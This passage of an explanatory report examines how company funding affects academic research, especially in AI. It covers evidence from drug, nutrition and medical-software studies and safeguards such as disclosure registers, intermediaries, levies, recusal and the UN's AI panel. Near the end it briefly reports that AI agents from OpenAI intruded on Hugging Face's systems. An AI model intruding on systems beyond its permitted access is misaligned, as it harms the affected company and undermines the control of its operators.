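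The publication data cover only biomedicine, so the study can't show whether computing researchers changed topics. They had reason to, because in 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA cut its funding for university computing research from $214 million to $123 million. The government justified the cut partly by citing growth in company funding. Researchers could run another test by linking the grants AI professors lost in the recent federal disruption to the professors' later funders and topics.

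| Study | Comparison | Effect | Field | Does it isolate company grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | The same researcher's papers with company and university teams | 6.8 points more likely to be in computer science, 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine | AI | No, it measures employment |
| Xia | Academics in counties that won or narrowly lost a plant | 19.7% more papers relevant to the plant | All fields | No, it measures the arrival of a plant |
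| Sohn | Universities near company laboratories and similar ones elsewhere | 28.5% more industry-relevant research | Agricultural biotechnology | No, it measures nearby company research |
| Babina and colleagues | Researchers whose areas lost federal money and others | 15% fewer papers, with basic research hit hardest | Biomedicine, for publications | No, total funding also fell |

Governments can change what academics study in much the same way. *Science under Threat?* (2026) reports that economists at American universities heavily dependent on federal money used a set of flagged words less, even though the government directly funds little economics research. Real or imagined pressure from university administrators may be one reason. Company support for a whole department could create similar pressure.

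### Three explanations for a gap in topics

Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of company-funded professors work on large language models, compared with 40 percent of unfunded professors. The companies may have steered the professors they fund toward the topic, or chosen people who were already working on it. Or they may have funded popular specialities whose researchers were moving to language models anyway.

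The survey can't distinguish between these cases, because the result is the same in each. The table gives invented figures for the share of professors working on language models before and after the awards. The comparison group is unfunded professors in the same specialities as the winners.

| Explanation | Funded, before | Funded, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
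| Companies redirected researchers | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Companies picked researchers already on the topic | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Both followed fashion | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

There is some evidence for all three in AI. Some of the academics Berman and colleagues interviewed said they had changed their agendas, which supports redirection. Companies pick people by topic, since their calls for proposals list the subjects they will fund, and Yue's citation results suggest they also choose prominent researchers. Fashion would explain why funded and unfunded papers turned to industry-funded work at almost the same rate.

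Companies can still change a field by choosing which researchers to fund, as Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection shows. This can happen without any professor changing topics, so a study that looked only for changes in individuals would miss it.

A before-and-after comparison could also miss redirection if professors change topics to win an award. They would already be working on the company's topic when the money arrived, so it would look as though the company had picked them for it. Xia's finding that academics moved before the plants opened makes this a serious possibility. To detect this, researchers would need to start tracking professors' topics before a call for proposals came out.

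Fashion is the hardest explanation to separate from company influence, because companies help set it. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies were involved. Academics may have followed because the methods worked, because reviewers expected them, or because companies had released the models. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or specialities with more and less industry presence. That could show whether companies had changed the direction of a whole speciality, including the work of academics who never took their money.

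## Evidence on findings and publication

Researchers have compared thousands of drug trials and found that those funded by the manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. The nearest equivalents for AI are two reviews of medical software, and neither gives good evidence that company funding made the products look better. No one seems to have made the same comparison for chatbots, benchmarks or safety evaluations.

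Company money might also affect how much academics publish. Professors with some industry funding report more publications than their colleagues, but those who depend heavily on it may publish less.

### Drugs, soft drinks and milk

Researchers usually sort studies of similar products by who paid for them, then count how often the studies in each group favour the product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 such papers on drugs and medical devices.

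| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Drew a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. They had too few papers on harms to say anything useful about them.

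Company-funded studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor methods don't explain their more favourable results. Cochrane's review concludes that sponsorship leads to these results through biases that the checks miss.

Part of the gap may arise because companies mainly fund trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But that wouldn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies. Since the conclusions of company-funded studies were also more favourable, some authors probably described their results too generously.

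More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023), Siena and colleagues examined heavily cited trials with company funding and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded only by companies, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because successful treatments attract citations. Results favoured the sponsor in 93 percent of trials analysed only by company staff and 87 percent of the rest, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

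*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007), the best-known study of its kind outside drug trials, examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two team members judged whether each article's conclusions were favourable without knowing who had paid for it, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions.

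The clearest result came from 35 studies that tested the drinks on people or human tissue. None of the 16 funded solely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 with no industry funding. Katan (2007) gives these counts in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, although he describes the 19 as including studies with mixed funding, which Lesser and colleagues had left out.

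If funding made no difference, the seven unfavourable studies could have fallen anywhere among the 35. The chance that all seven would fall among the 19 without industry money is:

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 0.007

Across all types of article, Lesser and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 7.61 for a favourable conclusion over an unfavourable one, with a confidence interval from 1.27 to 45.73. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

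Bosten and Kleinberg take the odds ratio of 7.61 to mean that industry-funded studies are seven times more likely to report favourable conclusions, which is a common mistake. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 70 percent of independent articles were favourable, their odds would be 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying by 7.61 gives odds of 17.8 for industry-funded articles, which means 95 percent would be favourable. They would then be about 1.35 times as likely to be favourable as independent articles, close to the figure for drugs.

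Lesser and colleagues suggest that companies may fund only studies whose results they expect to like, that researchers may design studies to suit the funder, or that someone may hold back unwelcome results. They couldn't tell which of these had happened. But every study funded by industry alone concerned either the funder's own drink or a competitor's, so the companies were clearly selective about topics.

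They also argue that industry funding is a different problem from the personal biases every scientist has. Personal biases tend to cancel out across a large field, since one researcher's career may depend on a theory and another's on disproving it, while industry money pushes findings in the same direction year after year. The argument is weaker when rival companies fund studies of each other's products.

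### Why the test is hard to run on AI

Medicine suits this kind of test, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, because most trial reports name their funders and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. This allowed Lundh and colleagues to draw on comparisons of more than 8,000 trials.

AI research usually lacks both features. Many papers don't disclose their authors' company ties. Developers also replace their models so often that two teams may never test the same version, whereas a drug stays the same for decades. A professor with a gift from Google is also often testing her own method, so Google may not prefer any particular result.

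Scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare because the tests may have been run under different conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports released with openly downloadable language models. Only eight reran the rival models under a single setup, and 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports. If company-funded papers reported higher scores than others, the difference might come from the test setup rather than the funding.

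Outside evaluations would help, but only eight of the 40 reports included one, and outside evaluators aren't necessarily independent. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares how much detail developers and third parties report in their evaluations, but it doesn't sort the evaluations by funder. A professor who evaluates a Google model while holding a Google grant would presumably count as a third party.

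Social media research also lacks a test of whether researchers with company ties reach different conclusions about the same topic than those without. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave that question to future work.

A good test for AI would have many teams, some funded by the developer and some not, evaluate the same version of one model for the same risk. Someone who didn't know the funders would then judge how favourable each report was. An easier option is to look for generous conclusions, as Lundh and colleagues did. Bosten and Kleinberg have released the full text of the language-technology papers they studied, so researchers could check whether authors with company affiliations describe similar results more confidently. That would measure the effect of employment, though, so studying the effect of grants would require adding data on them.

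### Software that reads X-rays

Medical AI products are an exception, because several teams often test the same one. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. The software's makers had funded six of the studies.

When fracture-detection software worked alone, it found 94 percent of real fractures (its sensitivity) in company-funded studies and 89 percent in the others. It correctly passed 86 percent of healthy bones (its specificity) in company-funded studies and 90 percent in the others.

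The table shows what those figures would mean for 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show a fracture.

| | Company-funded studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 282 | 267 |
| Fractures missed | 18 | 33 |
| False alarms | 98 | 70 |
| X-rays read correctly | 884 | 897 |

The software found more fractures in the company-funded studies, but it also raised more false alarms and was slightly less accurate overall. A company that advertises how few fractures its product misses would welcome the higher detection rate, but a hospital worried about unnecessary scans might be concerned about the false alarms.

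Husarek and colleagues warn that companies may have exaggerated their products' effectiveness through selective reporting or favourable study designs. But they didn't test whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce, and the confidence intervals overlap. Only four company-funded studies tested the software alone.

The gap in sensitivity may also come from how the studies decided what counted as a fracture. Two of the studies without company funding checked the software against CT scans, which show fractures that an X-ray can miss, and reported the two lowest sensitivities, 42 and 72 percent. All six company-funded studies relied on X-rays. The companies may have preferred researchers who used the easier standard, which would be industrial selection, or it may be a coincidence, and two CT studies are too few to tell which.

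The software's main benefit doesn't seem to depend on company-funded research. Across all the studies that made the comparison, doctors who used the software found about 15 percent more fractures than doctors who didn't, and the figure was about the same in the independent studies alone. However, limiting the comparison to independent studies excluded very few, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

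### Software that finds polyps

There is much more evidence on software that analyses video during a colonoscopy and alerts the doctor to possible polyps (growths in the bowel). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 randomised trials of 16 such systems. The trials measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

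Ten of the 16 systems produced a statistically significant improvement. Shinozaki and colleagues then removed every trial in which an author had a tie to a manufacturer, including research funding, lecture fees or borrowed equipment. In the remaining 19 trials, only two systems still showed a significant improvement.

Removing 29 trials would make the estimates less certain even if all of them were sound, so this change doesn't necessarily mean that company ties had inflated the results. The result for one Chinese system lost significance even though its only trial had no recorded ties and stayed in the analysis. Its data hadn't changed, so the estimate had probably become less certain because the statistical model included fewer trials.

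A more direct check is to compare the two groups of trials. Shinozaki and colleagues list the patients and detections in each trial, and adding them up gives these totals:

| Trials | Number | Patients | Detection with software | Detection without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a company tie | 29 | 25,182 | 46.1% | 39.9% | 1.15 |
| With no recorded tie | 19 | 13,804 | 43.8% | 36.2% | 1.21 |

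The software improved detection by about 15 percent in the trials with company ties and 21 percent in the trials without. If companies had inflated the results, the first figure should be larger. A few big trials heavily influence these totals, but the median improvement was also lower in trials with ties, at 22 percent compared with 24 percent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

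The comparison is rough, because the two groups tested different systems in different countries. Just over half of the trials with ties took place at several hospitals, compared with seven of the 19 others, and large trials of that kind may produce more modest results. Some authors may also have had ties they didn't declare. One of the review's own authors works in a department endowed by Fujifilm, which makes one of the two systems whose results remained significant. He and his colleagues say the company played no part in the study.

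Still, this test covered nearly 39,000 patients and showed no sign that company ties made an AI product look better. The same may not be true of research on chatbots. These trials assigned patients at random, and nearly all measured the same outcome against ordinary colonoscopy. Someone evaluating a chatbot can choose the questions, the scoring and the rival models, which leaves much more room for a researcher's preferences to affect the result.

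### How much funded professors publish

Company money could increase how much professors publish by paying for students and equipment, or reduce it by taking up their time or requiring confidentiality, and studies have found both effects.

*Industry funding and university professors' research performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) found that professors in Norway with industry funding reported more publications than their colleagues. The money may have helped, but companies may also prefer to fund professors who already publish a lot.

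Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2010), in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity*, studied German professors and were more worried about industry funding. The larger the share of a professor's funding that came from industry, the less the professor went on to publish. Industry funding increased how often later patents cited the professor's own. Abdalla and colleagues cite this work as evidence that industry funding produces more patents, but citations measure a patent's influence, not how many patents a professor has.

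The Norwegian and German results can both be right, because the Norwegian study compares professors with and without company money, while the German study examines how much they depend on it. Suppose professors with no company money publish four papers a year, those who get 30 percent of their funding from companies publish five, and those who get 80 percent publish two. If more than two-thirds of company-funded professors are in the 30 percent group, company-funded professors will publish more on average than those without company money, even though the ones who depend heavily on it publish less.

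According to Bosten and Kleinberg, Muscio and colleagues found in 2017 that Italian academics' research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefits disappeared. The pattern varied by field, and medical researchers benefited only when the funding was substantial. AI departments therefore cannot take a single safe level of company funding from this research.

None of these studies isolates AI, and computer science professors may be in an unusual position. A single faculty award is closer to the modest funding associated with higher output. The German result is more of a concern for a laboratory that relies on several large contracts.

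### Delayed and missing papers

Publication counts can't show why a professor published less. She may have been busy with the company's project, the work may have been of more interest to the company than to journals, or the company may have asked her to keep something secret. The counts also don't distinguish delayed papers from others, and they omit papers that were never published.

Medical researchers can check for unpublished studies by comparing small trials with large ones. Results vary more among small trials, so some should find big benefits and others none. If the disappointing ones stay unpublished, the remaining small trials will show a larger average benefit than the large ones. Shinozaki and colleagues looked for this pattern in the colonoscopy trials and found no significant sign of it.

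Evidence can also be missing because no independent researchers have studied a product. When Husarek and colleagues did their review, only the developers had studied two of the fracture products, OsteoDetect and RBfracture. A doctor choosing between products would have had plenty of independent evidence on some and none on these two, even if nobody had suppressed a paper.

Missing results would be harder to detect in research on language models. Researchers can run a benchmark in an afternoon and discard the result, and few announce their tests in advance. A survey could ask AI professors whether a sponsor had ever delayed or stopped a paper, then compare the answers of professors who have contracts with the answers of those who have gifts. Delays among professors with gifts would point to informal pressure.

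### Disputes over Google's money

Because there is so little statistical evidence on AI, critics often rely on individual cases. In one of the best known, an American group called the Campaign for Accountability published a list in 2017 of academic papers it linked to Google's money. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that the group was funded by Oracle and that Google dismissed its work.

Oracle's funding is a good reason to check the list carefully, but it doesn't make any entry false. The bigger weakness is that the list has no comparison group of unfunded papers. Suppose 80 percent of the Google-funded papers on competition policy opposed regulating Google. That would look damning if only 40 percent of unfunded papers did, but would mean very little if 80 percent of them did too.

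Abdalla and Abdalla also cite journalists who found that large companies had funded some academics who had already expressed views the companies liked. These academics then published more papers supporting the industry's position, without disclosing the connection. Since their views came before the funding, this looks more like industrial selection than payment to change their opinions. Selection is easy in policy debates because a company can see in advance which side an academic is on.

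Timnit Gebru was a Google employee, but people often discuss her 2020 departure alongside cases about grants. She helped lead the company's research on AI ethics and said it had fired her over a paper that criticised large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared in 2021. Its first author, Emily Bender, was a professor at the University of Washington and didn't need Google's permission to publish.

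Google employed Gebru, so it could object to her paper and she could lose her salary in the dispute. A company that dislikes a professor's paper can usually only refuse the professor's next award, unless a contract gives it further rights. Abdalla and Abdalla give no example of a technology company making an AI professor change a result or withdrawing a grant because of a result.

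## Ways to limit conflicts of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Other safeguards let someone outside the company choose who gets its money, keep people with ties to the company out of certain decisions, or replace the company's money with other funding. Universities, funders and journals have tried most of these in some form, but no one seems to have measured whether any of them changes the findings of AI research.

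| Safeguard | Who pays | Who chooses the recipients | What the company can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Companies, universities or publishers | The company | Everything it could before, but in public |
| Intermediary | The company, often with a partner | A foundation or public agency | The theme, and whether the money continues |
| Levy or fixed share | The company | Depends on the design | What counts as its research budget, and access to its data |
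| Public computing | Taxpayers, often with donors | A public body or consortium | Access to its own models and data |
| Recusal | Journals, conferences and panels, mainly in time | The company | The research, but not the decisions about it |
| Refusal | The researcher who goes without | Other funders | Access to its own models and data |

### A public register

Abdalla and colleagues want the language-technology field to set up a central database of all financial relationships between authors and companies. They compare it to ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number. An editor could look up an author's ties instead of relying on the author to remember them. Statistics on these ties could also include professors who have no CV online.

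The most important choice in designing the register is who enters the data. If researchers do it, the register will have the same gaps as their competing-interest statements. American drug companies have to report their payments to doctors, and technology companies could do the same for professors. Google and Amazon already publish the names of their award winners, so adding the amounts would take little extra work. Company reporting would also spare poorer universities, where a small research office would struggle to keep the register up to date.

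The register would also need entries for institutions, because companies fund whole departments as well as individuals.

Software could help identify conflicts of interest. In *The Search for Conflicts of Interest*, Gaur, Balalau and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the ties that authors state in their papers, including in acknowledgements and funding information. They sorted the ties by type in a database and used the method to compare disclosures in two toxicology and pharmacology journals.

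Such software can find only ties that someone has written down. Software that read each paper on its own, even without error, would have missed the ties in more than half of the social media papers in which Bak-Coleman and colleagues found any.

Software that linked papers by the same author would catch more missing disclosures. If a professor thanked Google for a gift in one paper and declared no interests in her next, which evaluated a Google model, the software could alert the editor. The editor would still have to ask her, because the software might have confused two people with the same name.

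### What disclosure alone has done in medicine

Most reports of drug trials name their funders. This disclosure let researchers measure the gap that Cochrane's review found between company-funded trials and others, but it hasn't closed that gap.

Reviewers may not know how to use a conflict-of-interest disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some reviewers received the authors' disclosures and others didn't. The two groups gave papers almost the same average quality score. Perhaps the conflicts hadn't affected the papers, but reviewers who learn that a company paid for a study still don't know which of the authors' choices to distrust.

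Readers can also overreact to company funding. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted trials described as company-funded less, even when the methods were rigorous. A register could harm the reputation of good research in the same way.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it may make people feel free to be biased. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 for those who did not. The guessers who were warned discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than those who were not warned.

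Scientists may not react this way, because publishing a paper under one's own name is very different from advising a stranger about a jar of coins. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that declaring a conflict of interest resolves it.

### Letting someone else choose

A company can give its money to an intermediary that decides which researchers to fund. This is the most direct remedy for industrial selection, because the company can no longer pick researchers whose methods suit it.

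A company can fund research without choosing who receives the money, as Amazon did in a joint program with NSF on fairness in AI. In 2019 each committed up to $10 million over three years. NSF chose the winners through its own peer review, and Amazon had no say. But Amazon had agreed to fund research on fairness, not on topics such as the market power of cloud companies. A company has little to lose by giving up control over selection if it is comfortable with everything the winners might study.

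Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected in *Nature* that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. He had a point about the public half of the money, since NSF could have spent its $10 million on questions that no company would help to fund.

The Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced on 15 October that it, OpenAI and Anthropic would together commit $15 million to help mathematicians deal with the rapid growth of AI in their field. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked OpenAI's pledge to mathematicians' anger.

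The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). One aim is to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. The companies will also give the foundation's grant holders access to AI tools and computing.

The $15 million isn't all cash. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts Anthropic's share at $5 million, including computing and access to Claude. OpenAI is giving $5 million, plus computing and access to its models. If the three shares total $15 million, the foundation's is $5 million, and the companies are giving between $5 million and $10 million in cash.

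The conflict of interest is more direct here than in the fairness programme, because the companies are helping to pay for assessments of their own models' work. But mathematics offers unusual protection, because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, whoever paid for it. About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection came with Lean material.

Mathematicians still have to check the other results themselves and judge which ones matter. The reviewing standards they develop may also apply to the next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies don't choose who writes those standards, but a mathematician who hopes for a second grant might hesitate to propose strict ones.

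The main weakness of intermediaries is that they still depend on the donor. The AI for Math Fund, for example, is funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. It began with $9 million in December 2024 and received 280 submissions, according to UCLA Computer Science. XTX Markets was impressed enough to double the budget, and the fund announced 29 winning projects. Because a donor can also decline to renew its funding, an intermediary has some reason to avoid grants that would embarrass the donor. Companies could reduce this pressure by paying for several years in advance, with no right to take the money back.

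Competitions also take effort from teams that lose. About nine in ten of the fund's submissions won nothing. Teams at universities with professional grant writers can spare the effort more easily than other teams.

### A fixed share of company research budgets

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000, for research on AI safety and well-being, including mental health. A week earlier, its lawyers had argued in court that the company wasn't to blame for the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT.

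In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused OpenAI of paying very little for research that was bound to fail. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. OpenAI's total funding of $2 million would pay for about three such grants. They also argued that researchers most need OpenAI's records of how people use its products, which the company wasn't offering.

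Matias and Epps overstate the problem when they write that such underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. A researcher with $100,000 could interview patients or test a questionnaire for a larger study, but she couldn't follow thousands of people for years. A bigger grant wouldn't help her much if her question depended on chat records that only OpenAI has.

A company's grants can be a poor guide to its attitude toward research. In 2019, Meta announced grants of $50,000 to each of six scientists studying safety and well-being on Instagram. According to a court ruling, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing its own researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability.

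Their alternative is for AI companies to commit 3 to 5 percent of their annual research budgets to independent safety research, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson. For every $1 billion a company spends on research, that would provide $30 million to $50 million. OpenAI's $2 million would be 3 percent of a research budget of only:

$2 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ $67 million

Given OpenAI's revenue, its research budget is almost certainly many times larger than that. Under this rule, companies with combined research budgets of $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion would generate as much money as American universities recorded from all businesses for computing research in fiscal 2024.

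The proposal is modeled on the Human Genome Project, which from 1990 set aside 3 to 5 percent of its annual research budget for ethical, legal and social questions. This shows that the percentage is workable, but it is little evidence of whether companies would pay it, because the project was public and was dividing up its own budget. Even in that project, Matias and Epps say, the research kept up with new risks only when projects were free to challenge the genomics establishment. If companies did pay a fixed percentage, someone independent would still have to distribute the money.

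A company can drop a voluntary commitment after a damaging study. A tax would be harder to escape, and Abdalla and colleagues suggest that a tax on industry could pay for public research infrastructure. Companies would then argue about what counts as research. Training a new chatbot, for example, is both research and product development, and a company would save money by calling it product development.

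A levy could also reduce other funding. If Amazon had to pay $50 million and cut its fellowships by the same amount, researchers would gain independence but no extra money, and some students would lose their places. No government seems to have tried such a levy on AI companies. A government that did would have to protect the money from political interference.

### Public computing

Researchers who can use a public supercomputer have less need for a company's cloud credits. Unlike credits, public computing time doesn't tie them to one company's cloud or leave them hoping for a renewal.

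New York State has gone further than most governments in supporting shared computing for researchers. Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes in the state, began in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money for this purpose. That is about equal to the highest plausible estimate of companies' annual cash giving to American computing researchers. In *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026), the Simons Foundation offers money for research that uses Empire AI's computing resources.

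NSF began the National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024. It gives researchers time on government computers, but it also acts as an intermediary for companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, passing on computing and other resources they donate. The companies don't choose who receives these resources, but they can stop contributing.

Even a fully public computer would probably run on Nvidia's chips, but a university that buys chips is a customer and owes the seller no gratitude. A more important limit is that public computing doesn't give researchers company data, such as records of what teenagers ask ChatGPT.

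Poorer universities have the most to gain from public computing, since they can't afford large clusters of their own. They may also find it hardest to use, because that requires technical staff as well as a successful application. A public programme could deal with this by paying for support staff and reserving some computing time for universities that have little. Either measure would add to the cost, and the chips need replacing every few years.

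### Recusal for editors and reviewers

Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. It costs journals time, because they have to find someone else, but for most papers the cost should be small. About 30 percent of the named reviewers in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study had recent company ties. If that is typical, a journal that wants two reviewers without ties has to consider, on average:

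2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9 people

The number of candidates needed to fill two reviewer places depends heavily on how strict the rule is. About 14 percent of authors in the same study had ties to Meta. If the same share of potential reviewers did, excluding only those people from judging papers about Meta would require 2.3 candidates on average. In language technology, where 66 percent of professors had received company money at some point, excluding all of them would require about six.

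The narrow rule therefore looks practical even for AI conferences. They already ask reviewers about recent employers and co-authors, and could also ask about recent grants from the company whose product a paper evaluates.

The strongest objection to recusal is that it excludes the people who know the subject best. A professor who has worked with Meta's data may be the only available reviewer who can spot a mistake in how another team used it. An editor could ask her for comments on the data and leave the recommendation to others. Recusal also depends on someone knowing about the tie, so it would work better with a register of such ties.

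### The UN's scientific panel

Recusal is harder for advisers because they often judge a whole industry. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give governments assessments of AI's opportunities and risks, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two members from industry, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that, at the appointment vote, Ukraine's representative complained that the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank were a potential conflict of interest.

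The panel's members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. But the resolution that created the panel included no rules of procedure. Oweke points out that the panel's leaders have to write these rules, whereas governments decide the conflict-of-interest policies of the UN's climate panel.

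The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report didn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of members' interests. Members had to disclose their interests to the UN, but readers of the report couldn't see those disclosures.

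Tucker and colleagues stressed that this wasn't evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They compared it with three other bodies:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |

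They favoured publishing itemised declarations of interests and having a standing committee that could require members to recuse themselves. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no one could link a government's money to a particular piece of work. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

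On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to someone who funded OpenAI or Anthropic is more remote than a job at an AI company, and Barral's and Tadesse's jobs had been public since February. The acknowledgement still matters, because a panel that accepts it has conflicts needs a way to decide who should step aside. But it didn't satisfy the critics, and on 6 October Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still complained of the panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

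The panel's first short brief was about an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The brief treated this mainly as a problem with controlling AI models, and the critics thought it should have concentrated on OpenAI's conduct and legal liability. Company ties could encourage the panel's framing, but so could a sincere belief that such models are hard to control, which many researchers without company money share.

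If the four members employed by technology companies had stayed out of that brief, the other 36 could still have written it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have gone further by limiting the main committee to experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have had a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The panel could then have drawn on the knowledge of people who have built the most advanced models, nearly all of whom work for companies, without giving them a vote on the main committee.

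### Refusing the money

Some academics have turned down company money. In 2021, Luke Stark of Western University in Canada declined a $60,000 award from Google to protest the company's treatment of its AI ethics researchers, and the conference FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Some medical journals have gone further and refused to consider research funded by tobacco companies, *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013.

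Refusing corporate funding can make some research possible. Matias and Epps found in their own projects that grieving families who blame technology companies for a death won't talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A psychologist who accepts a $5,000 grant from OpenAI might lose access to the people she most needs to interview.

One objection to limiting corporate funding is that some research wouldn't happen without it. For the United States as a whole, federal agencies could in principle replace the cash. They would have to increase their spending on academic computing research by about 7 percent to replace the business money that universities recorded in fiscal 2024, or by 16 percent to replace the $406 million upper estimate. But federal grants have recently become harder to get, and the extra money wouldn't replace company data.

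Losing an award can be much more serious for an individual professor. An award of $60,000 pays for most of a doctoral student's year. A professor at a rich university may be able to find that money elsewhere, but one at a poorer university may have to do without the student.

A few professors refusing company money could even strengthen industrial selection. If those most worried about company influence stop applying, companies will choose from a group more comfortable with them, and that group will have more students and publish more papers. Professors could avoid some of this by refusing money only from companies whose products they evaluate. Someone who compares chatbots would turn down Google and OpenAI, but a professor who works on machine translation for hospitals could still accept a grant from either, provided she doesn't test their translation systems.
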